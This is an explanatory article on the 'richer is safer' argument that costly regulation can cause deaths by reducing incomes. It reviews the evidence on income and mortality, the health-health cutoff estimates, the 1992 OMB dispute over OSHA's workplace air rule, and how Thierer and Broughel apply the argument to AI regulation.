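# "Richer is safer": the argument that costly AI regulation can take more lives than it saves

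## Wildavsky's claim and the evidence that income protects life

"Richer is safer" is the thesis that rising wealth lowers people's risk of death, so that anything which makes a society poorer also makes it more dangerous. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put it forward in 1980 as an objection to the health and safety programmes that the US federal government had built up over the previous decade. Economists later turned the objection into a test for individual regulations, and the policy analyst Adam Thierer has carried it over to artificial intelligence. Applied to a single rule, the argument has four steps:

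1. The rule costs real income. Firms and households spend labour and materials on compliance, or go without something they would otherwise have made.
2. Lost income raises the risk of death.
3. Every costly rule therefore causes some deaths, whatever its purpose.
4. If those deaths outnumber the deaths that the rule prevents, the rule does net harm.

Part of the argument's appeal is that its result is measured in deaths instead of dollars. As Broughel and Viscusi (2017) point out in *Death by Regulation*, someone who refuses on principle to weigh lives against money can still ask whether a safety rule saves more people than it kills.

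The argument describes a risk-risk tradeoff, in which reducing one risk increases another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls tradeoffs between health risks a pervasive problem in regulation. Many are easy to trace. Airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 made flying more of a nuisance, so some travellers drove instead, and researchers estimate that road deaths rose. Fuel-economy rules can push carmakers towards smaller cars that protect their occupants less in a crash. Wildavsky's tradeoff works through the general level of income, so nobody can identify the individual victims, and the evidence that they exist has to be statistical.

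Economists normally judge whether a rule is worth its cost by a different measure, the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total that people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. A rule that costs $40 million per life saved fails this test, because people would rather keep the money. But it causes a net loss of life only if its cost per life saved exceeds the amount of spending that causes one death, which Broughel and Viscusi put near $100 million.

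Wildavsky's main target was the precautionary principle, the view that a possible serious harm can justify restrictions before the harm is proven. San Francisco adopted a version in 2003 that bars the city from postponing protective measures against serious or irreversible damage on the grounds that full scientific certainty is lacking. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky object that the principle works only by assuming "that there are no health detriments from the proposed regulation".

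### Wildavsky's essays and *Searching for Safety*

Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, argues that between 1870 and 1970 every gain in industry and wealth, "except possibly at the highest levels", came with greater protection against accidents and illness, and asks why the American government was now giving up wealth to remove risk. In a version printed the next year in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Wildavsky (1981) softened "every" to "almost every" and explained the pattern with British data showing that the lower the income, the higher the death rate, at every age. Those data compare income groups but do not follow people whose incomes changed.

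Wildavsky explains more clearly how he thinks wealth protects people in a companion essay, *Wealthier Is Healthier*, which began as a talk against national health insurance. He argues that money gives households slack, because they can hire a babysitter or a plumber and can afford to throw things away. Growth also brings inventions that improve health by accident. McCormick probably invented the reaper to raise farm output and profits, but it also improved nutrition. When two products differ only in how healthy they are, people tend to choose the healthier one, and many such choices improve health over time.

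Wildavsky called it "my intuition" that growth would do far more for health than the same money spent on medical care. Of his forecast that heavy medical spending would leave society less healthy, he wrote "This cannot be proved", since nobody can go back and recover the lost opportunities. He also allowed that health might stop improving above some level of income. This concession matters because the richest countries are the ones with the expensive safety rules. The later Econlib article omits this concession and describes the better health of people in rich nations as "a rule without exception".

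Eight years after the essays, Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* offered a theory to explain the correlation. He contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, usually through a central regulator. Resilience means letting many people try things, learning from what goes wrong, and holding general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that are useful against dangers nobody foresaw.

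Wildavsky used the term "trial without error" for policies that permit a new thing only once its safety is established. He argued that if nobody may act before knowing how the action will turn out, nobody can act at all, and old hazards that the new thing would have reduced go on killing people. *Risks in the Modern World*, a tribute from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, includes one of his favourite illustrations. Joggers sometimes die while jogging, but they are less likely to die of heart disease than sedentary people. Banning jogging to prevent those sudden deaths would also take away its protection against heart disease.

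The book leaves room for prevention. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Where either condition fails, he wanted more resilience. The theory also requires that one part can fail without bringing down the rest, because otherwise backups and competing trials don't protect the whole. Short thinks large, tightly coupled technical systems often violate this condition.

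Short also disputes Wildavsky's inference that, because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently detected, and Short credits some of the fall in mortality to public-health monitoring that activist governments helped bring about. If Short is right, part of the safety that Wildavsky attributed to wealth came from the kind of anticipatory government he was attacking.

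### Three claims under one slogan

"Richer is safer" can mean that people in rich countries live longer than people in poor ones, that the rich outlive the poor within a country, or that a small loss of income in an already rich country kills some of the people who bear it. Wildavsky had evidence for the differences between countries and between classes. The case against a particular safety rule depends on the claim about small losses, because a single rule imposes only a small loss.

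The Econlib article reports that American infant mortality fell from 140 per 1,000 live births in 1900 to 7 in 2002, and that typhoid, which killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the century, had almost vanished by 1950. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from income, and income may explain very little of the improvement in recent decades. *Mortality, Income, and Income Inequality Over Time* (Deaton and Paxson, 2001) compares Britain and the United States since 1950. It finds that mortality declined similarly in the two countries even though their patterns of income growth differed, and concludes that trends in income do not plausibly explain the declines.

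Comparisons between rich and poor people in one country do not by themselves show that income protects life. Econlib quotes a calculation by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as eliminating every hazard in his workplace. That holds only if the income itself causes the difference in survival. Illness also lowers earnings, and people who are patient tend to invest in both their schooling and their health. Parents may also do more for a child who was healthy to begin with. Each of these would make the rich outlive the poor even if income had no effect on survival.

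### When income changes by chance

Researchers try to separate the effect of money from the traits of the people who have it by looking for income changes unrelated to the recipient's health. Lotteries come close to providing such changes. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016), in *Wealth, Health, and Child Development*, matched 439,234 Swedish lottery prizes to national registers of deaths, hospital stays and prescriptions. They compared winners within groups in which chance alone decided the size of the prize. The prizes totaled almost $1 billion, most of it in sums worth between one and forty years of a typical Swede's disposable income.

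Among Swedes in general, an extra million kronor of wealth (about $140,000) is associated with a 2.8 percentage point lower risk of dying within ten years, or 2.1 points after adjustment for factors such as health, education and income. If wealth caused that gap, big lottery winners should have died noticeably less often than small winners, but the estimated effect was close to zero, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded an effect one sixth as large as the general pattern. An earlier study of Swedish players, by Lindahl in 2005, found that winning lowered the chance of death, but no previous lottery study of health had a prize pool close to this size.

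This seriously weakens the argument against costly rules but does not refute it. Sweden has universal, publicly funded health care, so a Swede who becomes poorer keeps access to medical care, and Cesarini and colleagues warn against applying the result to developing countries. Losing income also differs from winning money, because a household can save a windfall and live as before but has to give something up when its income falls.

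Recessions look more like what a costly regulatory programme might do, since they lower incomes across a whole country. Yet *In Money, We Survive* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2025) notes that several studies find mortality is procyclical, rising in booms and falling in slumps. It also describes work by Evans and Moore, who found that deaths rise just after people receive Social Security cheques, military wages, tax rebates and Alaska's yearly dividend. The likely reason is that people with new money go out, travel, and use more alcohol or drugs.

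Recessions are temporary and change much besides income, so this evidence cannot settle what a permanent loss of income would do. The national death rate can also fall even as some people are harmed. Broughel and Viscusi cite several studies in which unemployment damages the health of people who lose their jobs. Still, the fall in death rates during recessions is evidence against the simplest reading of "richer is safer", that a drop in national income promptly brings more deaths.

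The most instructive case comes from American pensions. In 1977 Congress corrected a formula that had been raising Social Security benefits too fast, and people born after January 1, 1917 received markedly less than people born just before, a gap known as the "notch". Snyder and Evans compared death rates on either side of the notch, using deaths from 1979 to 1990 among people over 65, and found that the group with higher benefits died at a higher rate. Most women drew benefits through their husbands' records, so their incomes barely differed across the cutoff, which made them a useful check. NBER's *Lower Social Security Benefits Reduced Mortality*, a summary of the study, reports no mortality gap among women and adds that smoking does not explain the gap among men. The retirees with smaller pensions had worked more after retiring, which may have kept them healthier.

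### Slow effects, children and the poor

Broughel and Viscusi, who defend the argument, reply that studies that detect no harm typically cover short periods, use adult subjects, or leave out mental health. They expect income to affect health slowly, through prolonged stress that wears the body down and through childhood poverty that lowers later schooling, earnings and health. On this view pensioners are the wrong people to study, and they read the notch as a sign that health becomes more resistant to income shocks with age.

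Newer evidence supports them about the delay but contradicts them about the old. Noghanibehambari and Fletcher re-examined the notch using records of about 490,000 men's deaths, running to 2005 instead of 1990. They took the difference in age at death between men born in 1917 and men born in 1916, and subtracted the same difference for men born in 1915 and 1914 to remove whatever normally separates neighbouring birth years. The men with reduced benefits died about one month earlier. The notch had cost them an average of $1,141 a year in 2020 dollars, so a loss of $1,000 a year corresponds to a life about 0.9 months shorter. When they counted only deaths between 65 and 70, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher found much the same small favourable effect of reduced benefits as Snyder and Evans, but the effect became unfavourable when they counted deaths up to 85.

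The result has two weaknesses. When men born in 1912 and 1913 are the comparison group, the estimate is similar, at 0.8 months, but no longer statistically significant. The records also cover only men who died, with no count of those still living. Other evidence supports the result. A separate set of national death records, followed to 2010, gives losses of 0.8 to 1.3 months, and the same cohorts show no gap in deaths before the new formula took effect. The result is probably the best evidence that a modest, lasting cut in income shortens lives in a rich country.

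It is also hard to reconcile with the Swedish lottery study. Cesarini and colleagues followed winners for ten years and found no sign of a benefit building up over time. The results may differ because one study concerns gains and the other losses, or because Swedes have a stronger safety net, but nobody has shown which explanation is right.

Evidence on children comes mostly from poorer places. In Mexico, researchers randomly assigned low-income communities to a cash-transfer programme, and the children in it grew taller, fell ill less often and developed better motor and cognitive skills. In South Africa, a pension improved the health of everyone in households that pooled their money. These studies measured growth and illness, not deaths, but Pritchett and Summers compared countries in 1996 and found that higher income reduces infant and child mortality. The evidence from rich countries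 is weaker. Cesarini and colleagues also tracked the winners' children. Wealth had no measurable effect on their school results, may have reduced obesity, and was followed by more hospital stays. For most measures of children's health, the study cannot rule out an effect as large as the gap between richer and poorer households, mainly because that gap is small. Its estimates do generally rule out effects as large as those in earlier studies that found a benefit.

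The evidence is much firmer for poor adults in a rich country. *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (Gelber, Moore and colleagues, 2022) studied 3.6 million Americans who began to receive federal disability payments between 1997 and 2009. The benefit formula replaces 90 percent of a worker's past monthly earnings up to a threshold, 32 percent of earnings between that threshold and a second one, and 15 percent of earnings above the second. If money affects survival, the line relating past earnings to mortality should change slope at those thresholds.

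At the lower threshold, where recipients got about $10,400 a year, an extra $1,000 a year cut annual mortality by 0.21 to 0.35 percentage points. The effect was similar, at 0.18 to 0.26 points, at a threshold that applies to recipients with dependants. At the top threshold, where payments averaged about $28,900, the researchers found no effect. The estimate for the lower threshold implies that taking $1,000 a year from each of a thousand recipients there, $1 million a year in all, would bring roughly two to three and a half extra deaths a year. These recipients are very sick and die at about ten times the rate of other working-age adults, so the figure is a poor guide to the general population. Gelber and colleagues write that studies of the general population in developed countries generally find that income has little or no effect on mortality.

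In the notch, too, the loss of life was more than six times as large among men with less than twelve years of schooling as among better-educated men. So the number of deaths a rule causes through lost income depends heavily on who pays for it. A rule that raises the price of heating or food takes money from people for whom a thousand dollars affects survival. If the same cost comes out of a large company's profits, most of it falls on people for whom no one has found such an effect, unless the company later passes it on through lower wages or higher prices.

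A rule that costs $1 billion a year takes about $3 from each American, and no study can detect what losing $3 does to a person's chance of dying. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that harm shrinks in proportion to the loss, so that 300 people who lose $3 each suffer about as much in total as one person who loses $900. Something like this may be true, since in a large population a few people are always close to skipping a prescription or putting off a repair. But when regulators estimate cancer deaths from traces of a chemical by scaling down from large doses, they likewise assume that harm stays proportional to dose all the way to zero, and the Wildavskys' Econlib article rejects that method as unscientific.

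## How a regulatory cost is converted into deaths

To convert a rule's cost into deaths, economists use a cutoff, the cost they expect to cause one death. With a cutoff of $10 million, a rule that costs $100 million a year causes ten expected deaths a year, so it has to prevent more than ten to reduce mortality. This comparison of deaths caused with deaths prevented is called health-health analysis. American estimates of the cutoff run from about $8 million to more than $120 million in 2015 dollars, and most of that spread comes from disagreement about method. The direct method estimates the cutoff from differences in mortality between income levels, while the indirect method derives it from what people will pay for safety.

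### Estimates from death rates

The simplest direct estimate uses only incomes and death rates. *When safety kills* (1983), a draft in the computer scientist John McCarthy's files, fits a straight line to these figures for the American states. On that line, each extra dollar of income per person goes with 0.00043 fewer deaths a year per thousand people. An extra dollar each for a thousand people is $1,000, so one death corresponds to $1,000 divided by 0.00043, or about $2.3 million. The draft includes a caution that a state where many people retire will tend to have both a lower average income and a higher death rate, even if neither causes the other.

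Ralph Keeney, a decision scientist at the University of Southern California, built the first formal model in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990). He used three inputs: how the yearly risk of death varies with income, how many families have each level of income, and how much of the cost each family pays. For the first, he used data from 1960, with incomes restated in 1980 dollars. On his curve, the risk of death falls steeply as income rises from low levels, then flattens out. Paying for a rule slightly lowers each family's income and slightly raises its risk. The sum of those increases is the expected number of deaths, and dividing the total cost by that number gives the cutoff.

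*Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, includes a curve that Keeney derived from a Los Angeles study. On this curve, a man's yearly risk of dying is about 9 in 1,000 at a family income of $15,000 and about 8 in 1,000 at $20,000. Taking $5,000 a year from each of a thousand men with family incomes of $20,000, or $5 million in all, would therefore cause about one extra death a year. The curve is nearly flat above $20,000, so the same loss adds little to the risk for men in richer families.

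The spending level at which one indirect death occurs therefore depends on who pays. Keeney's estimates ran from $3.14 million to $7.25 million in 1980 dollars, and the higher figure became the famous one. Keeney assumed that low income causes poor people's higher mortality and asked what would follow. He described his numbers as "very preliminary", and later told GAO that he had wanted to draw attention to possible indirect deaths, not to establish the spending level at which one occurs.

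*Health-Health Analysis* (Lutter and Morrall, 1994) gave the test its name and put the cutoff at $9 million to $12 million. *Health Transfers* (Kuchler, Teague and colleagues, 1999) describes their data as incomes and mortality rates in 101 countries over a number of years. Lutter and Morrall call the cutoff "willingness to spend" and treat it as a multiple of the VSL. It must exceed the VSL because people spend only part of each dollar on safety, so they must lose several dollars before they cut their safety spending by one dollar.

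### Why these estimates are probably too low

Peter Sinsheimer objected in 1991 that Keeney had inferred what happens to individuals from averages for census tracts, which are small neighbourhoods. A poor tract may have a high death rate without its poorer residents being the ones who die. Sinsheimer also objected that some third factor might make people both poor and unhealthy. In *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (1997), Keeney addressed the first objection by using records of individuals, but he did not control for other causes. He found one death per $5 million if everyone pays the same amount, and one per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to income.

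Chapman and Hariharan (1994), in *Controlling for Causality in the Link from Income to Mortality*, tried to remove the effect of illness on earnings by controlling for people's initial health, and estimated one death for every $12.2 million of cost in 1990 dollars. No set of records lists every earlier illness, so the estimate probably still includes some of that effect.

V. Kerry Smith and two colleagues published the most damaging test in 1994. When they reanalyzed Lutter and Morrall's data with more controls, the estimated effect of income shrank to a tenth of its former size and was no longer statistically significant. An effect one tenth as large implies a cutoff about ten times as high, near $100 million. But the data were also compatible with no effect, in which case regulatory costs would cause no deaths in this way.

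Statistical controls can overcorrect as well as undercorrect. Broughel and Viscusi point out that the effect of income disappears in some studies when they adjust for education, even though a family's income affects how much schooling its children get. If that schooling protects the children's health as adults, the adjustment hides part of income's effect. Broughel and Viscusi still accept that the direct estimates are probably too low.

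The economist W. Kip Viscusi had another reason to distrust low cutoffs. In *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts* (1996), he noted that Americans appeared willing to pay between $3 million and $7 million to avert one expected death. If every $9 million of spending also caused a death, then spending $7 million to save one life would cause nearly 0.8 deaths, and people willing to pay that much would get a net saving of only about 0.2 lives.

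### Viscusi's formula

Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, avoided the correlation between income and mortality altogether. Let *q* be a worker's chance of survival, *s* the level of safety that a rule requires, *h* the worker's own spending on health, and *y* the worker's income. The rule changes survival by

Δq = (∂q/∂s)·Δs + (∂q/∂h)(∂h/∂s)·Δs + (∂q/∂h)(∂h/∂y)·Δy

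The first term is the protection the rule provides. The second accounts for people taking fewer precautions of their own once the rule protects them. The third is the harm done when people pay for the rule and have less left to spend on health.

The cutoff comes from the third term. In it, ∂h/∂y is the marginal propensity to spend on health, the share of an extra dollar of income that goes to health. The other part, ∂q/∂h, is the amount of survival that one more dollar of health spending buys. People who weigh health against other things they could buy will keep spending until the last dollar buys survival at exactly the price they are willing to pay, which makes ∂q/∂h equal to 1/VSL. Losing a dollar then reduces survival by the marginal propensity divided by the VSL, and the loss that adds up to one death is

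cutoff = VSL ÷ marginal propensity to spend on health

Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million and people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health. A rule that costs them $100 million leads them to cut $10 million of health spending that would have prevented one death. In 1994, Viscusi estimated that a cost of $50 million leads to one death, within a range of $30 million to $70 million.

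Broughel and Viscusi updated the calculation in 2017 with a VSL of $9.4 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation recommended for 2015. They obtained the marginal propensity by multiplying the share of income that Americans spend on health by 0.7, on the view that a 10 percent rise in income increases health spending by about 7 percent. National accounts put the share at 17.8 percent. Household surveys, with an allowance for insurance premiums that employers pay, put it at 10.9 percent. The two marginal propensities are therefore 0.1246 and 0.0763:

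- $9.4 million ÷ 0.1246 = $75.4 million
- $9.4 million ÷ 0.0763 = $123.2 million

The midpoint is $99.3 million. Their update for 2019, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), gives a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones, using Broughel and Viscusi's adjustments for inflation.

| Study | Basis of the estimate | Cutoff (millions of 2015 dollars) |
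|---|---|---|
| Keeney, 1990 | Death rates by income, neighbourhood data | 8.1–18.8 |
| Lutter and Morrall, 1994 | Incomes and mortality in 101 countries | 14.7–19.7 |
| Chapman and Hariharan, 1994 | Individuals, with a control for earlier health | 20.6 |
| Keeney, 1997 | Death rates by income, individual data | 8.2–22.9 |
| Viscusi, 1994 | VSL and health spending | 84.5 |
| Broughel and Viscusi, 2017 | VSL and health spending | 75.4–123.2 |

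Broughel and Viscusi claim "significant confidence" that rules costing more than $123.2 million per life saved will raise mortality. Their inputs do not justify that much confidence. Their formula uses 0.7 for the response of health spending to income, but they cite estimates from 0.4 to 1.6, which would give cutoffs from about $33 million to about $216 million.

A bigger uncertainty is whether marginal health spending saves one life for each VSL spent. The indirect method avoids the dispute about causation only because it assumes this rate and doesn't measure deaths. If the last dollars that families spend on health go towards comfort, or treatments that don't prolong life, the true cutoff is higher and may have no upper limit. But health spending can also be far more effective than the formula assumes. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that expanding Medicaid, the public insurance programme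 for poor Americans, saved lives in several states at a cost of $327,000 to $867,000 per life. If the health spending that people give up were that effective, and they gave up ten cents of it for each dollar lost, the cutoff would be below $10 million.

The formula also counts only health care as spending that protects people. Better food, housing and cars save lives too, and counting them would lower the cutoff. But some people with more money smoke more or gain weight. In 1999, Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi tried to include the effects of income on smoking, exercise and drinking. Their estimate was about $15 million in 1990 dollars, less than a third of Viscusi's earlier figure. Broughel and Viscusi left such behaviour out because newer studies have produced conflicting results on how income affects it.

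A single national cutoff also hides large differences between people. The mortality figures for the poorest disability recipients imply a cutoff of less than $500,000 for them.

### What a higher cutoff changes

Answering the objection about causation raised the cutoff several times over, so fewer rules exceed it. In a list that Viscusi compiled in 1996, five federal rules then in force cost between $17 million and $28 million per life saved, in 1984 dollars. One was the 1987 limit on benzene in workplaces set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). All five exceed the cutoff under every direct estimate in the table but fall below it under both indirect ones. OSHA's limit on formaldehyde, at $72 billion per life saved, exceeds the cutoff under every estimate.

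Broughel and Viscusi applied their cutoff to nine air-pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The average estimates of cost per life saved ranged from $200,000 to $24 million, so all nine pass easily. They add that each rule's 90 percent confidence interval includes zero lives saved, so a net loss of life is possible. That is true, but the same uncertainty means the rules could also save more people than the average estimates suggest, and a test that compares expected deaths has to use the averages.

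Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi (2000) estimated that most of the 24 federal regulations they studied increased mortality, but that the 24 together reduced it. The effective rules prevented more deaths than the others caused. This supports checking rules one at a time, but not the claim that safety regulation as a whole kills people.

Kuchler and colleagues did one of the few analyses that identify who would bear a regulation's cost. Raw oysters from the Gulf of Mexico carry a bacterium that killed about 17 people a year, nearly all of whom already had liver disease or weak immune systems. Banning the harvest from April to October would prevent those deaths, but the people who harvest and process the oysters would lose income. Using Keeney's later estimates, the researchers calculated that this loss would cause 8 to 12 deaths a year. The ban would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, but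 it would shift some of the danger from people who eat oysters to people who harvest and process them.

Health-health analysis adds little where regulators are already allowed to weigh costs against benefits. The cutoff is about ten times the VSL, so a rule whose mortality benefits are too small to pass a health-health test would also fail a cost-benefit test on those benefits. Lutter and Morrall had made the same observation earlier with their lower figures. Viscusi regards such tests as a weaker substitute, useful for removing the worst rules when the law forbids cost-benefit analysis.

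The indirect method also makes the argument less appealing to people who refuse to put a price on life, because its formula includes the VSL. A defender can answer that the formula uses the VSL only to describe how people spend their money. Still, anyone who thinks economists measure the VSL badly has equal reason to doubt the cutoff.

### The 1992 dispute over workplace air

The idea first reached the courts in *UAW v. OSHA* (1991), when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed an OSHA rule on locking machines so that they cannot start during maintenance. Judge Stephen Williams wrote a separate opinion disputing the car workers' union's apparent assumption that setting standards without balancing costs always protects workers better. He used Wildavsky's argument that lost income leads to deaths, citing *Searching for Safety* and Keeney's estimate, which he gave as $7.5 million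 per death "under certain assumptions". Williams conceded that healthy people may simply earn more. He proposed using a figure of this kind as a ceiling on the value that regulators give to a life, since spending beyond it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews draft regulations for the White House, soon used the number with less caution. OSHA had proposed limits on hundreds of air contaminants in construction, shipyards and farming. It expected the rule to prevent 8 to 13 deaths and 31,000 illnesses a year, and to cost up to $163 million a year. On March 10, 1992, James MacRae of OMB divided $163 million by $7.5 million, concluded that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year, and suspended the review. *Regulation*, a Reason magazine article sympathetic to OMB, reports that twelve Democratic senators wrote to President Bush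 to protest the action, calling it "cruelly insensitive". Senator John Glenn asked GAO to investigate.

In a report published that July, GAO rejected OMB's analysis on almost every point. It argued that researchers had shown that wealth and health are correlated, but not that one causes the other, and that OMB had treated an illustrative calculation as a general law. Keeney told GAO that OMB had not applied his model properly, though he agreed with the spirit of the exercise. GAO also calculated that even if construction workers bore their industry's whole $145 million share, each would lose only $29 a year, which was very unlikely to seriously affect anyone's health. By Keeney's figure, $145 million would still cause about 20 deaths, or one for every 250,000 of the 5 million construction workers, a risk too small for any study to confirm or rule out.

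OMB also compared Keeney's figure, which was in 1980 dollars, with an OSHA estimate from 1992. Allowing for inflation raises the cutoff to roughly $12 million and lowers the expected deaths from 22 to about 13, no more than the top of OSHA's range for deaths prevented. Viscusi's 1994 cutoff lowers them to about three, so the rule that OMB stopped in the best-known use of health-health analysis against a regulation would have passed this later version of the test.

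The legal dispute was about whether OMB could ask the question. A 1970 law directs OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances as far as is "feasible". The Supreme Court decided in 1981 that the law does not require a cost-benefit analysis for limits on these substances, and two appeals courts later read the decision as forbidding one. GAO considered OMB's method a cost-benefit analysis under a different name. It thought a true comparison of risks would have weighed the danger of installing exhaust hoods against the danger of breathing the air. OMB officials disagreed, and said they had only "raised questions".

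Broughel and Viscusi later replied that the two methods are different because one gives its answer in dollars and the other in deaths. But for a rule whose only benefit is preventing deaths, both methods divide the cost by the number of lives saved and compare the result with a threshold, about $10 million in one case and $100 million in the other. GAO was right that costs decide the outcome, even though the two thresholds rest on different reasons. Sunstein goes further than Broughel and Viscusi and argues that courts should treat a decision that increases total risk as "arbitrary and capricious", which would make it unlawful.

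Paul Portney, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, gave OMB qualified support in 1992, saying that needlessly expensive regulation "takes a human toll". Two years later he and Robert Stavins were more sceptical of the method, arguing that Congress already weighs such tradeoffs when it writes laws, and that only large losses of income, such as from losing a job, are likely to damage health. Broughel and Viscusi answer that Congress often ignores tradeoffs even when it has the analysis, as it did when it required expensive automatic controls on trains. On small losses, they cite Keeney's finding that a cost causes about as many deaths when the whole public shares it as when one industry bears it. But Keeney's model assumes a smooth curve on which even the smallest loss adds some risk, so his finding is not independent evidence that small losses kill.

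Portney and Stavins also complained that the test counts deaths and ignores illness. Broughel and Viscusi think this seldom matters, because preventing deaths is usually the largest benefit of a safety rule. The air-contaminants rule may well have been an exception. OSHA expected it to prevent 12,000 illnesses a year serious enough to keep people off work, and OMB counted none of them in its calculation.

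## How the argument is used against AI rules

Critics of AI regulation describe three ways a rule can cause deaths. Compliance can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. A rule can also delay a product that would have saved lives, or stop people from learning by trial and error how to make a technology safe. Only the claim about income is the "richer is safer" argument. Someone who doubts that small losses of income kill anyone can still accept the claims about delay and learning, which could be true even if compliance cost nothing.

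Writers often combine these claims. In *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition*, Thierer and Chilson warn in a single sentence that heavy regulation will "weaken the US economy" and hamper technologies that could save lives. They present the weaker economy as a benefit to foreign competitors, not as a cause of death.

### Thierer and permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, set out his general position in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017), a paper by Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, applied it to AI. They would let people experiment with new technology by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Without such a case, they write, "problems,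 if they develop at all, can be addressed later". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer calls this default the crucial issue for AI policy.

The 2017 paper says precautionary rules lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices, slower growth and a lower standard of living. Wildavsky would have added that a lower standard of living leads to more deaths. Thierer and his coauthors don't make that argument, use the phrase "richer is safer" about AI, or give a figure for deaths caused by lost income. They quote Wildavsky for a different point, that regulators often guess wrong about which things are dangerous and make up for it with blanket bans.

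Their evidence that precaution lowers income is also weak. They compare the United States, which left the early internet largely unregulated, with the European Union, which adopted strict privacy rules in 1995. Eleven of the 20 leading internet companies in 2015 were American and none were from the EU. But the paper also reports a growing consensus that much of the gap is cultural, because Europeans are less tolerant of business failure. If so, looser rules would have recovered only part of the lost income. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), calls the supposed tradeoff between regulation and innovation a "false choice".

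Thierer allows for exceptions in the 2017 paper, which says that an AI technology may warrant more regulation when the threat is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read literally, this standard requires a danger to meet all five conditions, so a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would not qualify. Health-health analysis has no such threshold, because it multiplies the number of possible deaths by their probability.

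Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, adds that precaution may be necessary for particular uses that pose serious risks, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. For autonomous weapons, he recommends constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies. He thinks international agreements can help against some malicious uses of AI, but he rejects a global regulator. He considers bans and pauses futile, even for weapons that might threaten humanity, because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries are building.

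### Products that arrive late

Thierer and his coauthors estimate only the deaths caused by delay. In a 2016 filing to the US road-safety regulator, Thierer and Caleb Watney projected how many more people would die on the roads if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars. A 5 percent delay would lead to 15,500 more deaths over 31 years, a 10 percent delay to 34,600 over 33 years, and a 25 percent delay to 112,400 over 40 years.

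These projections assumed that driverless cars would be much safer than human drivers, which nobody had yet shown. Some evidence now supports that assumption. CEPA, a think tank, reports that driverless cars from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, are 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injures someone and 2.3 times less likely to be in a police-reported crash.

Those figures count crashes and injuries, not deaths. For deaths, CEPA cites Waymo's own simulation of almost a decade of fatal crashes in Arizona. In the simulation, replacing either car in a two-car collision with a driverless one prevented most of the deaths.

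Regulators seldom have to decide whether driverless cars are safer on average. For example, a state might consider barring them from freeways because they handle roadworks badly. Whether the ban would lead to more deaths depends on how the cars perform on freeways, which can't be judged from an average over all kinds of road.

The argument about delay therefore depends on the product. It is strong when the product has a good safety record and a rule, rather than unfinished engineering, is delaying it. If the product is still more dangerous than what it would replace, delay saves lives. A rule on automated hiring doesn't delay any life-saving product unless the rule is so broad that it also covers medical software. Thierer and his coauthors warn against such broad rules and want lawmakers to treat different uses of AI separately.

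### Learning from mistakes

Thierer takes the claim about learning from Wildavsky. He argues that people often find sensible solutions to hard problems only through trial and error, and cites nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation as fields where American regulation cut that learning short. Reason applies Wildavsky's criticism of "trial without error" to the more than 500 state AI bills that Thierer has counted. The Cato Institute (2025) adds that AI changes so fast that governments may always be reacting to new developments with rules that soon become obsolete, which it calls the "pacing problem".

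In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss Thierer's position and agree that AI will be unusually difficult to regulate well. But one of their reasons counts against waiting: people tend to miss exponential trends until it is too late to respond effectively. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because flu was more common. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. If the harms of AI grow in the same way, a government that plans to address problems later may not notice them until they are already large.

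Trial and error works only if somebody notices the error. The maker of a driverless car finds out when it crashes, but people wrongly rejected by a hiring program rarely learn why, and its developer may never hear about it. In such cases, a rule that requires audits or incident reports can increase what people learn. The rule still costs money, but the argument for learning by trial and error supports it. That argument is a much stronger objection to rules that forbid trials than to rules that make the results public.

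### Broughel's count of deaths

James Broughel, an economist who worked at Mercatus before he joined the Competitive Enterprise Institute, applies the income argument to AI. OMB, which had suspended its review of the workplace-air rule in 1992, released a draft memorandum on November 1, 2023, on how federal agencies should manage the AI systems they use. Broughel responded with *Important question*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute blog post whose full title includes the question of how many people new AI regulations will kill. He urged agencies to count the deaths that their AI policies would cause through lost income. He gave OMB the same advice in a formal comment dated December 5, 2023.

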